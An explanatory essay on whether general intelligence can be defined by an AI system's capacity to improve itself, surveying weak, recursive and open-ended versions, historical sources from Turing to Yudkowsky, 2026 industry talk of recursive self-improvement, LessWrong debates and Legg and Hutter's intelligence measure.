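# Self-improvement as a definition of general intelligence: the case for it and the objections to it

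## What it means to define general intelligence by self-improvement

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including ones the system wasn't built for. Researchers call a machine with that ability an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they have never agreed on how to recognise one. Most definitions compare the machine with people. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has collected several of these, including OpenAI's description of systems "generally smarter than humans" and Google DeepMind's of AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead defines AGI as a system that efficiently picks up skills outside its training data. Under a less common proposal, a system is generally intelligent if, and only if, it can improve itself.

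The clearest statement of the proposal is a reader's comment under *The Crux List*, a 2023 post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the forum LessWrong. It defines AGI as the "capability for open-ended development", which a system has once its further progress no longer depends on human researchers. Such a system needs only time and some data-centre maintenance to reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, and can eventually become arbitrarily capable in any domain it pursues. Another reader had complained that people on the forum used "AGI" both for a machine that can reason about many kinds of problem and learn new things, which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, more or less was already, and for a machine capable of wiping out humanity. The comment's definition differs from both uses, because it excludes GPT-4, which no amount of running time would improve without more human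 research, and does not require the power to wipe out humanity.

The commenter recommends this threshold because it matters for policy and forecasting. This is a practical reason to use the threshold, and a weaker claim than saying it captures what general intelligence is. People replying in the thread raised difficult cases for this definition, including natural selection.

### General, narrow, self-improving

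A narrow system performs well in one domain, or a few, and cannot learn others. A program that plays perfect checkers, for example, has no way to represent a bus, and more practice at checkers will not change that, so it will never draw up a bus timetable. A person who has never thought about timetables can read up on them and produce a passable one within a week or so.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews half a century of attempts to build a program that learns as people do. The programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) makes the related point that "Genericity is not the same as generality." Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms work on many problems, provided that small changes lead gradually towards a solution,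 but using a widely applicable method does not make a system generally intelligent.

Self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds its successor, and the result scores better on some measure. Successors are hard to exclude from this definition. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that a program that keeps rewriting itself may end up with almost none of its original code, which makes it unclear what the "self" was. He suggests thinking of such a program as a system trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly treats the "self" as purely structural, with no philosophical significance.

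The work can also extend beyond one program. People, other programs, hardware and tests may all help produce the next version, and together they make up the improvement loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes loops that spread across AI agents, human researchers and automated evaluators, and adds that anyone who speaks of autonomous self-improvement must specify how much the humans do, and where.

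Current research uses "self-improving" both for a model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake and for an agent that rewrites its own codebase. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that these differ in kind. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts the cases by what lasts. Local improvement vanishes when the task ends, persistent adaptation carries over into later tasks, and recursive development changes the procedures by which the system generates, evaluates or accepts its future updates. Correcting a draft is local and leaves the system unchanged, so it should not count as self-improvement in the sense that a definition of general intelligence needs.

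Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-improvement that also makes a system better at improving itself further. In Yampolskiy's phrase, the system "gets better at getting better". He gives the example of a system that buys more memory chips of the kind it already has. It will perform better, but it will be no better at improving itself. To qualify as RSI, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. The example is debatable, since more memory could sometimes help a system do better research too. But the distinction still holds, because it depends on whether the gain improves the process that produced it.

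### Three versions of the definition

How much self-improvement should the definition require? There are three answers in play, and arguments that work against one can miss another entirely.

Under the weak version of the definition, a system is generally intelligent if and only if it can produce a version of itself that scores better on some measure, even if it can do so only once and in only one domain.

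The recursive definition requires recursive self-improvement, meaning that the new version of the system must be better than the old one at making improvements as well as at performing tasks. The system can still have outside help, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the process will continue forever.

The open-ended version is the one in the LessWrong comment. It requires self-improvement without outside help, without a fixed limit and in any domain. Spelled out: pick any domain, and any level of skill that is physically attainable in it, and some later version of the system will reach that level with nobody stepping in along the way. So there can be no ceiling, that is, no level of ability that the system approaches and does not pass. (Physics presumably sets one eventually. The condition only makes sense if it excludes limits that belong to the system, not limits that belong to the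 universe.)

The recursive and open-ended versions each imply the weak one, but neither implies the other. A system might become a better researcher with every generation and still hit a ceiling, because the remaining improvements get harder faster than it gets better. Conversely, blind trial and error with unlimited time might reach any level without ever becoming more efficient at searching. The second case is far-fetched as engineering, but the definition still has to cover it.

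### What a definition has to do

Defining general intelligence by self-improvement implies two claims. Self-improvement must be necessary for general intelligence, meaning that every generally intelligent system has it, and also sufficient, meaning that any system that has it is generally intelligent.

Defending one of these claims makes the other harder to defend. Requiring a more demanding kind of self-improvement excludes more narrow programs, but it also excludes more generally intelligent systems. The weak version is therefore most vulnerable to counterexamples from narrow programs that tune themselves, and the open-ended version to counterexamples from general minds that stay roughly as they are. Humans are the obvious problem for the open-ended version, because they are generally intelligent but none has yet redesigned their own brain.

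The definition must also avoid circularity. If "improve" means "become more generally intelligent", anyone who applies the test must already know what general intelligence is, which the definition was supposed to explain. Yampolskiy's account of improvement runs this risk. He considers measuring improvement by speed and error rates, but finds that these measures suit programs with a single task. For general-purpose software, he writes, the improvement people mainly want is a higher degree of intelligence, which he would estimate with IQ tests adapted for machines.

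Finally, the definition is useful in practice only if people can apply it before the outcome is known. It can be easy to show that a system fails the open-ended version. GPT-4, for example, does not get better when left running. Showing that a system meets it is much harder, because no finite run of successes proves that the next step will succeed. Waiting for the system to reach superintelligence would settle the question, but too late for the policy uses that the commenter had in mind. People therefore need earlier evidence, such as the system's record at research, from which to infer whether it will keep improving.

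One clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Suppose somebody defines a mammal as an animal that bears live young. This condition is not necessary, because the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs. It is also not sufficient, because guppies are fish and bear live young. The definition is wrong, but it is still an excellent rule of thumb, and a zoo visitor who relied on it would rarely make a mistake. Similarly, even if self-improvement fails as a definition of general intelligence, it may still be good evidence of general intelligence, or a milestone worth watching for its own sake.

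A counterexample is clear, though, only if people can judge whether the system is generally intelligent without first asking whether it improves itself. They can do this by looking at how broadly it learns. A defender of the definition can reject that check and stipulate that "AGI" means whatever passes the self-improvement test. No counterexample can refute a stipulation, but what the defender then shows about "AGI" doesn't automatically apply to general intelligence as everyone else understands it.

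### From the child machine to seed AI

Most of the distinguished thinkers whose work led to this definition predicted that intelligent machines would improve themselves, or that self-improvement would be an easy way to build them. They did not claim that general intelligence consists in self-improvement.

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program for an adult mind directly. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, in the hope that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The child machine learns, but teachers do much of the improving, and Turing does not define intelligence by the machine's capacity to learn.

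The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that launched AI as a field, mentions self-improvement by name. John McCarthy and his co-authors listed seven aspects of the AI problem, and the fifth reads, in part: "Probably a truly intelligent machine will carry out activities" that are best described as self-improvement. This makes self-improvement a probable result of intelligence, which is at most a hedged version of the necessary condition. Hall quotes the full passage, which adds only that some schemes for self-improvement deserve further study.

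The mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata that build other automata have a "critical size" of complexity, below which the process degenerates and above which it can become explosive, with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. This idea has a similar structure to the open-ended version. But the property von Neumann called "completely decisive" was complexity, and he did not say that a machine above the critical size would be generally intelligent.

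I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, made an argument that is still widely quoted. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good defines ultraintelligence by superiority in every intellectual activity and derives self-improvement from it, which is the reverse of defining intelligence by self-improvement. He is also describing something well above general intelligence, and a machine could learn in every domain yet still be a mediocre designer of machines.

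Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, came nearer to the definition in 1966. In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Minsky predicts that a rapid evolutionary process will begin once programs have "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". As the machine improves itself and its model of itself, people will begin to see the phenomena they associate with words like "consciousness", "intuition" and "intelligence" itself. Minsky does argue from self-improvement to intelligence, but he is still forecasting what will happen over time. His forecast is also slightly awkward for the definition, because if intelligence appears only after the process has run for a while, the machine could improve itself before it was intelligent.

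Yudkowsky gave the idea its modern vocabulary. LessWrong's reference entry defines his term "seed AI" as an AGI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with very little intelligence and work its way up to the human level or beyond. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the now-standard account of recursive self-improvement, in which the system expands its capacity to improve rather than only getting better at its tasks. He therefore used the capacity to improve to define recursive self-improvement, not general intelligence. His description of a seed AI already included general intelligence, and self-improvement only distinguished it from other kinds of AGI.

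Yudkowsky would not welcome a one-line definition of general intelligence, because he describes it as a large system of interdependent, specialised parts and blames AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence. He does expect even a primitive general intelligence to be a useful tool for building a better one, but that is a claim about what general intelligence is good for rather than a definition of it. Hall's "universality", a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, is closer to the open-ended version of the definition, though Hall explicitly leaves open whether human intelligence reaches it.

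### The change of vocabulary in 2026

For years AI companies called their goal "AGI", but in 2026 "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) began to replace the term. Much of the attention followed Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that, as of May, the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet." According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase then spread quickly on social media. OpenAI wrote of early signs of RSI in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to it. Others suspected marketing, or pointed out that agents that write code on request are far from agents that run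 the whole research effort.

On 6 September OpenAI published two documents on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company focuses its research towards RSI because he sees that as "the only way to remain at the frontier". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) set out measurements of progress and repeated the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that *Research acceleration* did not spell out the acronym RSI. "I think it's their new AGI," he wrote. The joke is fair but slightly exaggerated, since the same document opens with a sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and Pachocki lists "a personal AGI" for everyone among the company's three priorities.

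The definition probably appeals in part because RSI gives companies something to count. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Anthropic said in September that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, where "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. There is no comparable figure for how close a system is to general intelligence. But these figures measure activity inside an improvement loop that includes many people, and OpenAI cautions that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers do.

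The new term is also vague, like the old one. Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that leading companies define RSI differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others require the AI to do the work fully autonomously. By the looser definition, RSI has been happening for years, as the computer scientist John Thickstun told the agency, because people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic's definition is far stricter about autonomy, but it does not include "any domain", so a system could meet it by being very good at AI research and little else.

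A company can adopt recursive self-improvement (RSI) as its goal without defining general intelligence as self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* treats RSI as one possible route from AGI to superintelligence. On that view, a system can be generally intelligent before it starts improving itself recursively, and even if it never does.

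## The case for the definition: from one ability to all the others

Turing proposed a child machine because programming an adult mind directly would take too long. Hall adds that an adult mind can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so the programmers would have to write those abilities at some point. They might as well write them first and leave the machine to learn the rest. The main argument for the definition is an extreme form of this reasoning: a system that can improve itself can start with very little else, because it can acquire whatever it lacks.

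In steps:

1. A system that can improve itself without limit can give itself any ability it lacks.
2. A system that can acquire any ability is generally intelligent.
3. A system that cannot improve itself in this way depends on its makers for each new domain.
4. A system that depends on its makers for each new domain is not generally intelligent.

If steps 1 and 2 hold, self-improvement is sufficient for general intelligence. If steps 3 and 4 hold, it is necessary.

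A system that can't read Portuguese could notice the failure, collect Portuguese texts, train a new version of itself on them and check the result. It could then do the same with tax law, without its engineers having to think about either subject. If the engineers did this work instead, the system might read Portuguese just as well, but the ability to move into a new domain would be theirs.

Steps 2 and 4 are conceptual and follow almost directly from what "general intelligence" means. The only gap is that step 2 sets no time limit. A system that needed ten thousand years to learn whist would satisfy it, but most people would hesitate to call that system intelligent.

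Step 1 is true by definition under the open-ended version, which already contains the words "in any domain". The hard part is then finding out whether a given system meets the condition. The recursive version requires only that the system get better at improving itself. Whether such a system will ever learn Portuguese and tax law is an empirical question, because a gain in one domain has to transfer to others.

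Step 3 is an empirical claim under every version and is the easiest to doubt. It doesn't account for a system that learns in every domain without ever changing its learning machinery. Most people would describe themselves in roughly this way.

### Hall's universality

The argument also works only if unlimited self-improvement is possible. If it isn't, the open-ended version of the definition implies that nothing, including humans, is generally intelligent. Hall tries to show that something could reach universality, his name for the level at which self-improvement has no limit. He borrows the word from the theory of computation, where any machine above a modest level of complexity can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hall asks whether learning has a similar level.

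Hall doesn't count building a mind of equal ability as self-improvement. If humans eventually built an artificial mind as capable as their own, that mind could build another of the same level, but it wouldn't follow that either the humans or the machine could build something better, and then something better again. Speed doesn't count either, because a fast mind can have the same limits as a slow one. Hall extrapolates from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, that ten years after the first human-level AI the same program would work a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and get through a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He admits that it is hard not to think of such a machine as more powerful than a human.

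Hall weighs the case for universality against examples of animals and programs whose learning stalled. He is most persuaded by the argument that science as a whole keeps learning even though each scientist is limited. Four of his other arguments don't rely on teamwork.

The most mathematical argument concerns algorithmic probability, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. To predict how a string of symbols will continue, Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the string so far. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the program's influence. The method is provably complete, meaning that it will find any regularity in the string. No computer can carry it out exactly, but computers can approximate it, and Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He concludes that no theorem could limit learning to some fixed level.

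Hall calls this result "only suggestive", and that seems right, because it removes one possible objection without supplying an example. The approximations improve when somebody provides more computing time, which is very different from a program redesigning itself. One of Hall's footnotes also points to a difficulty. If a computer could carry out the method, one could defeat it by working out each prediction and building a string that does the opposite. The same trick works against any program that makes predictions. A self-improving program that runs without outside input and all its later versions still amount to one program, so some string exists that it will never learn to predict. Such strings are contrived, and nobody would call a system unintelligent for failing to predict them, but they mean "any domain" can't be quite literal.

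Hall also draws an analogy with living cells. Cells reproduce themselves all the time, but engineers had not built a factory that could, and someone who had never seen a cell might have concluded that no machine ever would. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine shows how it can be done. One part builds whatever a set of instructions describes, another part copies the instructions, and the machine reproduces when the instructions describe the machine itself. Hall suggests that a mind might contain a similar "concept constructor" and could grow by writing more software for itself, much as a young animal grows on small meals before it can manage large ones.

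The analogy weakens the inference from "nobody has built one" to "nobody can". But a cell that divides produces its equal, and Hall has just explained why that isn't enough. The growing animal is a better comparison, though even reptiles that grow throughout their lives grow more slowly as they age.

Evolution gives Hall stronger evidence because it is a real process that has kept going. He compares it with AM, a 1970s program that searched for new mathematical concepts, did well at first and then stalled. Both search through possibilities and build on what they find. Each new structure adds to the possibilities to search, so evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers could probably adapt it if they understood it.

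Evolution is good evidence that open-ended improvement can happen, but it is awkward support for the definition, because hardly anyone considers natural selection a general intelligence. Hall thinks evolution may be universal in his sense. If it is, either universality isn't sufficient for general intelligence, or defenders of the definition have to explain why evolution doesn't count as a system improving itself.

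The last of the four compares humans with their close relatives. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from about 5 million years ago and have nearly the same genes. Yet Hall puts the number of chimpanzees at about 100,000, and he calculates that about as many humans are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Hall thinks a gap this wide needs a qualitative explanation, and that "a general, unlimited learning ability fits the bill".

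A general ability would fit the evidence, but the word "unlimited" goes beyond it, since a species could overtake all its relatives and still have a limit it hasn't reached. LessWrong readers also raised a rival explanation when they argued over the same question sixteen years later.

### Generality as a threshold

Hall notes that many people feel there is no set limit to what they could learn. He compares them to slow Turing machines with short tapes, computers that could work anything out given more time and memory. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, bases a theory on a similar comparison in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023).

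A machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a calculating machine he designed in the 1820s, could only tabulate a certain family of functions, so it wasn't Turing-complete. His later Analytical Engine could choose its next instruction based on its results so far, and in principle it could have computed anything a modern computer can. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is similarly all-or-nothing, in that a mind either has all the parts it needs to build any further skill or can do dramatically less.

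On this account, humans have the full set of abilities. They can form a mental model of anything that mathematics can describe, and when a model gets too big for working memory, they compress it. For example, they can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market. Their only remaining limits are on how much they can keep in mind, and pen and paper can ease these. Ruthenis adds that any capable agent would need this modeling ability, because the world is larger than the agent's mind and it can't know in advance what kind of thing it will have to understand next.

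Modelling alone isn't enough. Ruthenis sees general intelligence as the ability to turn a description of something new directly into a plan, and uses noughts and crosses as an example. Suppose you had completely forgotten the game, and somebody explained the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. You might rehearse some games in your head, but you wouldn't start with random moves, because you could see from the rules that the centre square is worth having.

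A system with a fixed stock of methods, however large, gets new ones only when an outside training process adds them, while a system that can devise its own methods can grow through its own thinking. Ruthenis writes that this is "exactly the point at which things like recursive self-improvement become possible". He uses the term in a sense that also covers a person who works at getting better at something. One commenter remarked that Ruthenis's notion of general intelligence overlaps strongly with recursive self-improvement.

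If Ruthenis is right, the two properties go together because the same machinery produces both. The theory also helps with the weak point in step 1, the transfer from AI research to everything else. Ruthenis denies that anybody could build a brilliant researcher confined to one field. Inventing a new branch of mathematics requires a system to master ideas unlike any it has encountered before, and a system that can do that has the basic machinery for every other subject too. Still, Ruthenis treats self-improvement as something that general intelligence makes possible, not as its definition.

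A commenter called cfoster0 objected to the analogy with Turing-completeness because Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Computers with a single type of instruction are Turing-complete, and so is Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. If minds are like that, neural networks from 1995 may already have met the standard, and something else explains why some systems are better than others. A machine that can run any program may also have no good way of finding the program it needs. This is a serious problem for the bootstrapping argument, because a system that could run any improvement but couldn't find one would never start improving.

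Ruthenis replied that a general mind needs not only Turing-completeness but also a planner that can use whatever the mind has just modelled, and that such a planner is useful only with a rich model of the world. If something simpler had been enough, Ruthenis argued, programmers would have found it last century. According to cfoster0, programmers already have such planners. AIXI, a theoretical design that plans with every computable model of its surroundings, is about as general as a planner can be, yet approximations of it haven't performed as well as that generality would suggest.

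cfoster0 also offered the rival explanation of human success, that humans may think with much the same basic equipment as other animals, and that language let them pool what they learned and pass it on. Ruthenis thinks that language and culture already require the general ability. Another reader objected that if culture were all it took, many more species should have developed a sophisticated culture. Nobody in the thread had evidence to settle this, which weakens the case for a threshold.

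The claim that research requires a fully general mind is open to a similar doubt. As cfoster0 pointed out, people once thought that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required some core of generality, and engineers then automated them piecemeal. If AI research can be automated in the same way, a system could keep improving at it without being able to do much else.

### Universal, but not exploding

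Ruthenis had defended the same view in January 2023, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. A sceptical reader asked what makes a system an AGI, and remarked that increasingly general systems "persistently don't explode". The reader argued that humans are universal in the sense that they can think up new ways of solving problems, evaluate them and adopt the ones that work, and that a language model reasoning step by step in writing might do the same. The reader asked what observation would show that such a model wasn't universal if it did all this and no intelligence explosion followed. The reader also asked how anyone would know that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the period, wasn't already an AGI if somebody gave it an open-ended goal and let it delegate work to copies of itself.

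A defender of the definition needs a sign of universality other than an explosion. Otherwise, "universal systems explode" can never turn out false, and we learn nothing from it about any system that hasn't exploded yet.

Ruthenis proposed testing a model on a board game it has never encountered, either found or invented, that is about as complex as chess. The rules would be explained in text, with pictures if the model can process them. Ruthenis predicted that a model that isn't yet an AGI would play worse than an average person who is also learning the game for the first time. If a model could learn in unfamiliar domains like this and didn't undergo an intelligence explosion, Ruthenis would accept that the theory was wrong, unless the model's developers had deliberately trained it to be short-sighted.

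The test measures how well a model learns something new, not whether it improves itself. Ruthenis therefore treats general learning and explosive growth as separate properties, with a theory that the first leads to the second. A model with general learning but no explosive growth would refute that theory. Someone who defines AGI by open-ended self-improvement couldn't count the model as a refutation, because by their definition it was never an AGI, however well it learned the game.

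Ruthenis had doubts about the test from the start. Somebody would have to specify how complex the game must be and how different from known games, and nobody knows in which directions models generalise easily. Ruthenis didn't expect to be "confident in any metric we'd be able to come up with". A few months later, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis was more doubtful, writing that success at a new game "doesn't prove much" because the game might be so similar to familiar ones that a blend of known strategies would win it. Inventing a new science without human steering would be proof enough, but most people couldn't pass that test. Ruthenis mainly hoped for tools that would let researchers look inside a model and find the machinery of general intelligence directly.

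A commenter under the post proposed an intermediate test, which is to remove every trace of one scientific field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data and see whether the model can reinvent the field from the problems that gave rise to it. Ruthenis had already considered a related test, training a model on everything known up to some date and checking whether it can make later discoveries. If the gap is short, the model might succeed by connecting a fact from physics with a fact from biology when no single human happened to know both. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, success would take genius, and most generally intelligent people would fail. Some interval between the two might work, but Ruthenis didn't know how to find it.

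The same commenter granted that universality is all-or-nothing, but still saw no reason for a sudden jump. The ingredients could improve smoothly until the system became universal. Better AI already helps people build better AI, and it isn't obvious that a feedback loop inside the system would be much stronger than this existing one. Ruthenis answered that a universal system could keep making progress as fast as it could think, without waiting for experiments, as human science must. This works only if existing data already contain the answers to many open questions. Ruthenis took narrow AI's success at predicting how proteins fold as a sign that they do.

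Another reader suggested some arithmetic under which both sides are partly right. Take the sum a + ar + ar² + …, which comes to a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. With r at 0.5 the total is 2a. At 0.8 it is 5a, at 0.9 it is 10a, and at 1 it grows without bound. Let a be a first improvement, and let r be the size of each further improvement relative to the one that made it possible. A developer could raise r gradually, see steadily larger gains, and then cross a real threshold at r = 1. This is probably the best picture of how a sharp line could emerge from gradual progress, but it makes the large assumption that r stays constant as improvements get harder. And r would depend on the available hardware as well as on the program, so the same program could be above the line in one data centre and below it in another, which would be a strange result for a definition of intelligence.

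In the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents do much of the research work while people supervise. These figures fit gradual progress better than a sudden jump, but they don't rule out a threshold. Ruthenis expects a weak general intelligence to look, from the outside, much like a very good system that isn't yet general.

### The practical merits

Even someone who doubts that a threshold exists might prefer this definition because it avoids comparing machines with people. A definition such as "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans it means, or how to rank a machine that is excellent at chemistry but very bad at planning meals. Self-improvement compares a system with its own previous version, which would make sense even if humans had never existed. In practice, testing may still involve a comparison with people, as in Ruthenis's board-game test, where the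 bar was an average human beginner.

Developers can train a system on any list of tasks they know about, so a high score may reflect the training more than general ability. The definition also avoids fixing such a list in advance, because the test is whether a system can extend its own abilities. But a tester still has to choose some domains to check, and any of them may be too similar to ones the system has already learned.

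The LessWrong comment that proposed the definition recommended it for policy and forecasting, and its usefulness there is its strongest practical merit. While AI progress depends on human researchers, a forecaster can reason from how many there are and how fast they work, and a government that wants to slow progress can deal with them directly. Neither method works once a system can improve itself without them. A threshold based on matching humans could miss this change, since a machine might do most office jobs as well as a person without much affecting the pace of AI research. But a system that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else could bring the change about, and a government would have just as much reason to watch for it whether or not anyone called it generally intelligent.

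## What counts as an improvement

Comparing a system with its previous version avoids an argument about which humans to compare it with, but someone still has to choose what to measure. A chess program that searches twice as deeply wins more games but takes longer over each one. Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure used, so the definition is incomplete without one.

### Generality, a fixed score or the system's own choice

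The natural measure of improvement is general intelligence itself, but using it could make the definition circular, because a tester would already have to know which of two versions of a system is more generally intelligent.

A defender could reasonably reply that people can tell who is taller without having decided how tall someone must be to count as tall. In the same way, they might be able to rank systems by general intelligence without knowing where on the ranking general intelligence begins. The definition would then set that threshold at the lowest level from which a system can improve itself. This isn't circular, but nearly all of the account of general intelligence now comes from the ranking, and the definition adds only the threshold. The threshold can also fall in an odd place. If a system near the bottom can move up one level and a system far above it can't improve at all, the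 lower one meets the weak version of the definition and the higher one doesn't.

Suppose instead that improvement means a higher score on a fixed task, such as winning more games of checkers. Counting wins requires no theory of intelligence. But a narrow program can meet this definition by getting better only at checkers. Requiring improvement without limit doesn't exclude it either. Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that researchers have completely solved checkers. A program that taught itself perfect play would therefore have no improvements left to make.

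A third option is to let the system choose its own measure, but then almost any system can count as improving itself. A program that adds a line to its log file every night, and measures itself by the length of the file, improves every night. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes a similar point about intelligence tests for animals, that if the measure were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. People also choose their own measures. A pianist who gives up the piano for pottery gets worse by one measure and better by another, and nobody objects, because the choice seems sensible for a person. A defender of the definition could require the system's choice to be sensible too, but would then have to explain what makes it sensible without appealing to general intelligence.

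### Legg and Hutter's measure

The obvious way to fix the problem with a fixed score is to add more tasks, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extend this approach about as far as possible. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts on an environment and receives observations and rewards from it.

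One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that policy wins only 18% of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to guessing two wins 81%.

The formal measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

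where:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action (or a probability for each possible action).
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
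- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some agreed computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on rewards.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

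A toy version has three environments instead of infinitely many, and unrealistically short programs. One agent, a specialist, plays a board game perfectly but does badly in the other two environments, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lever that pays when pressed | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The game with biased coins | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
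| The board game | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The specialist's total is 0.1/8 + 0.2/16 + 1.0/64, or about 0.041. The generalist's is 0.9/8 + 0.7/16 + 0.4/64, or about 0.163, which is four times as much.

Suppose self-improvement is measured by Υ, and the specialist rewrites itself so that its score on the board game rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Its Υ rises by 0.5/64, about 0.008, so it has improved itself by the broadest measure anyone has proposed, without learning anything outside the game. If the generalist can't change itself at all, then under the weak version the specialist is generally intelligent and the generalist isn't, even though the generalist has the higher Υ.

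A defender could fix this by requiring Υ to be high as well as rising. But a high Υ already means that the agent does well across a very wide range of environments, which is roughly what people mean by general intelligence. Requiring Υ to rise as well would then only exclude the generalist, whose Υ is not rising.

Self-improvement also has no separate place in the measure because π is the whole rule that leads from any history to the next action. If a program rewrites its own code after a hundred rounds and plays better from then on, the old code, the rewriting and the new code all belong to one π, with one value of Υ. That value already includes any reward gained by the rewriting. It doesn't distinguish between an agent that reached its score by changing its code, one that reached it by ordinary learning, and one that never needed to learn. AIXI, the theoretical design that gets the highest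 possible score, never rewrites itself.

The open-ended version does better here, since a low scorer that could keep improving without limit would eventually overtake the generalist. The psychologist H. Woodrow had a similar idea long ago, defining intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter quote him and ask whether, on such a view, a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They think the disagreement is about time. Solving a hard problem immediately may only show experience, and solving it in the very long run may only show patience, because trying a vast number of solutions can eventually work. They therefore associate intelligence with learning as quickly as the problem allows.

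The time allowed can change which of two agents does better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Anyone who defines general intelligence by eventual improvement would favor the second agent, and has to specify how long an agent gets to improve.

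Υ is also hard to use. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score, and the weights depend on which computer the testers agree on. A defender of the self-improvement definition might reasonably want something easier to measure, but anyone who rejects Υ for these faults still needs another way to measure improvement.

### Chalmers's way round the problem

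The philosopher David Chalmers wanted an argument for an intelligence explosion that would hold even if no single quantity deserved the name "intelligence". In *The Singularity* (2010), he therefore replaced a measure of intelligence with two capacities, G and H.

In Chalmers's argument, G is a self-amplifying ability, meaning that a system with more G is also at least proportionally better at creating systems with G. His example is programming ability, since a better programmer could write a program that is a better programmer still. H is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. Chalmers assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and that a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. If both assumptions hold and nothing interferes, each generation of systems has more G than the last, and H rises with it.

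This avoids the circularity, because a tester can measure programming ability without any view of what general intelligence is. A defender could therefore say that a system is generally intelligent if it has some self-amplifying capacity and its other abilities improve along with that capacity.

But the claim that other abilities will rise is empirical. A precise lathe can help machinists make the parts for a more precise lathe, so precision is self-amplifying in a loose sense. Better lathes also lead to better clocks and engines, but they don't improve unrelated abilities, such as speaking Portuguese. Chalmers has cognitive capacities in mind, and programming is surely more closely connected to tax law than a lathe is, but only observation can show how closely. He accepts this. He treats the connection to any particular ability as a substantive question, and he finds it more plausible for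 doing science than for being happy.

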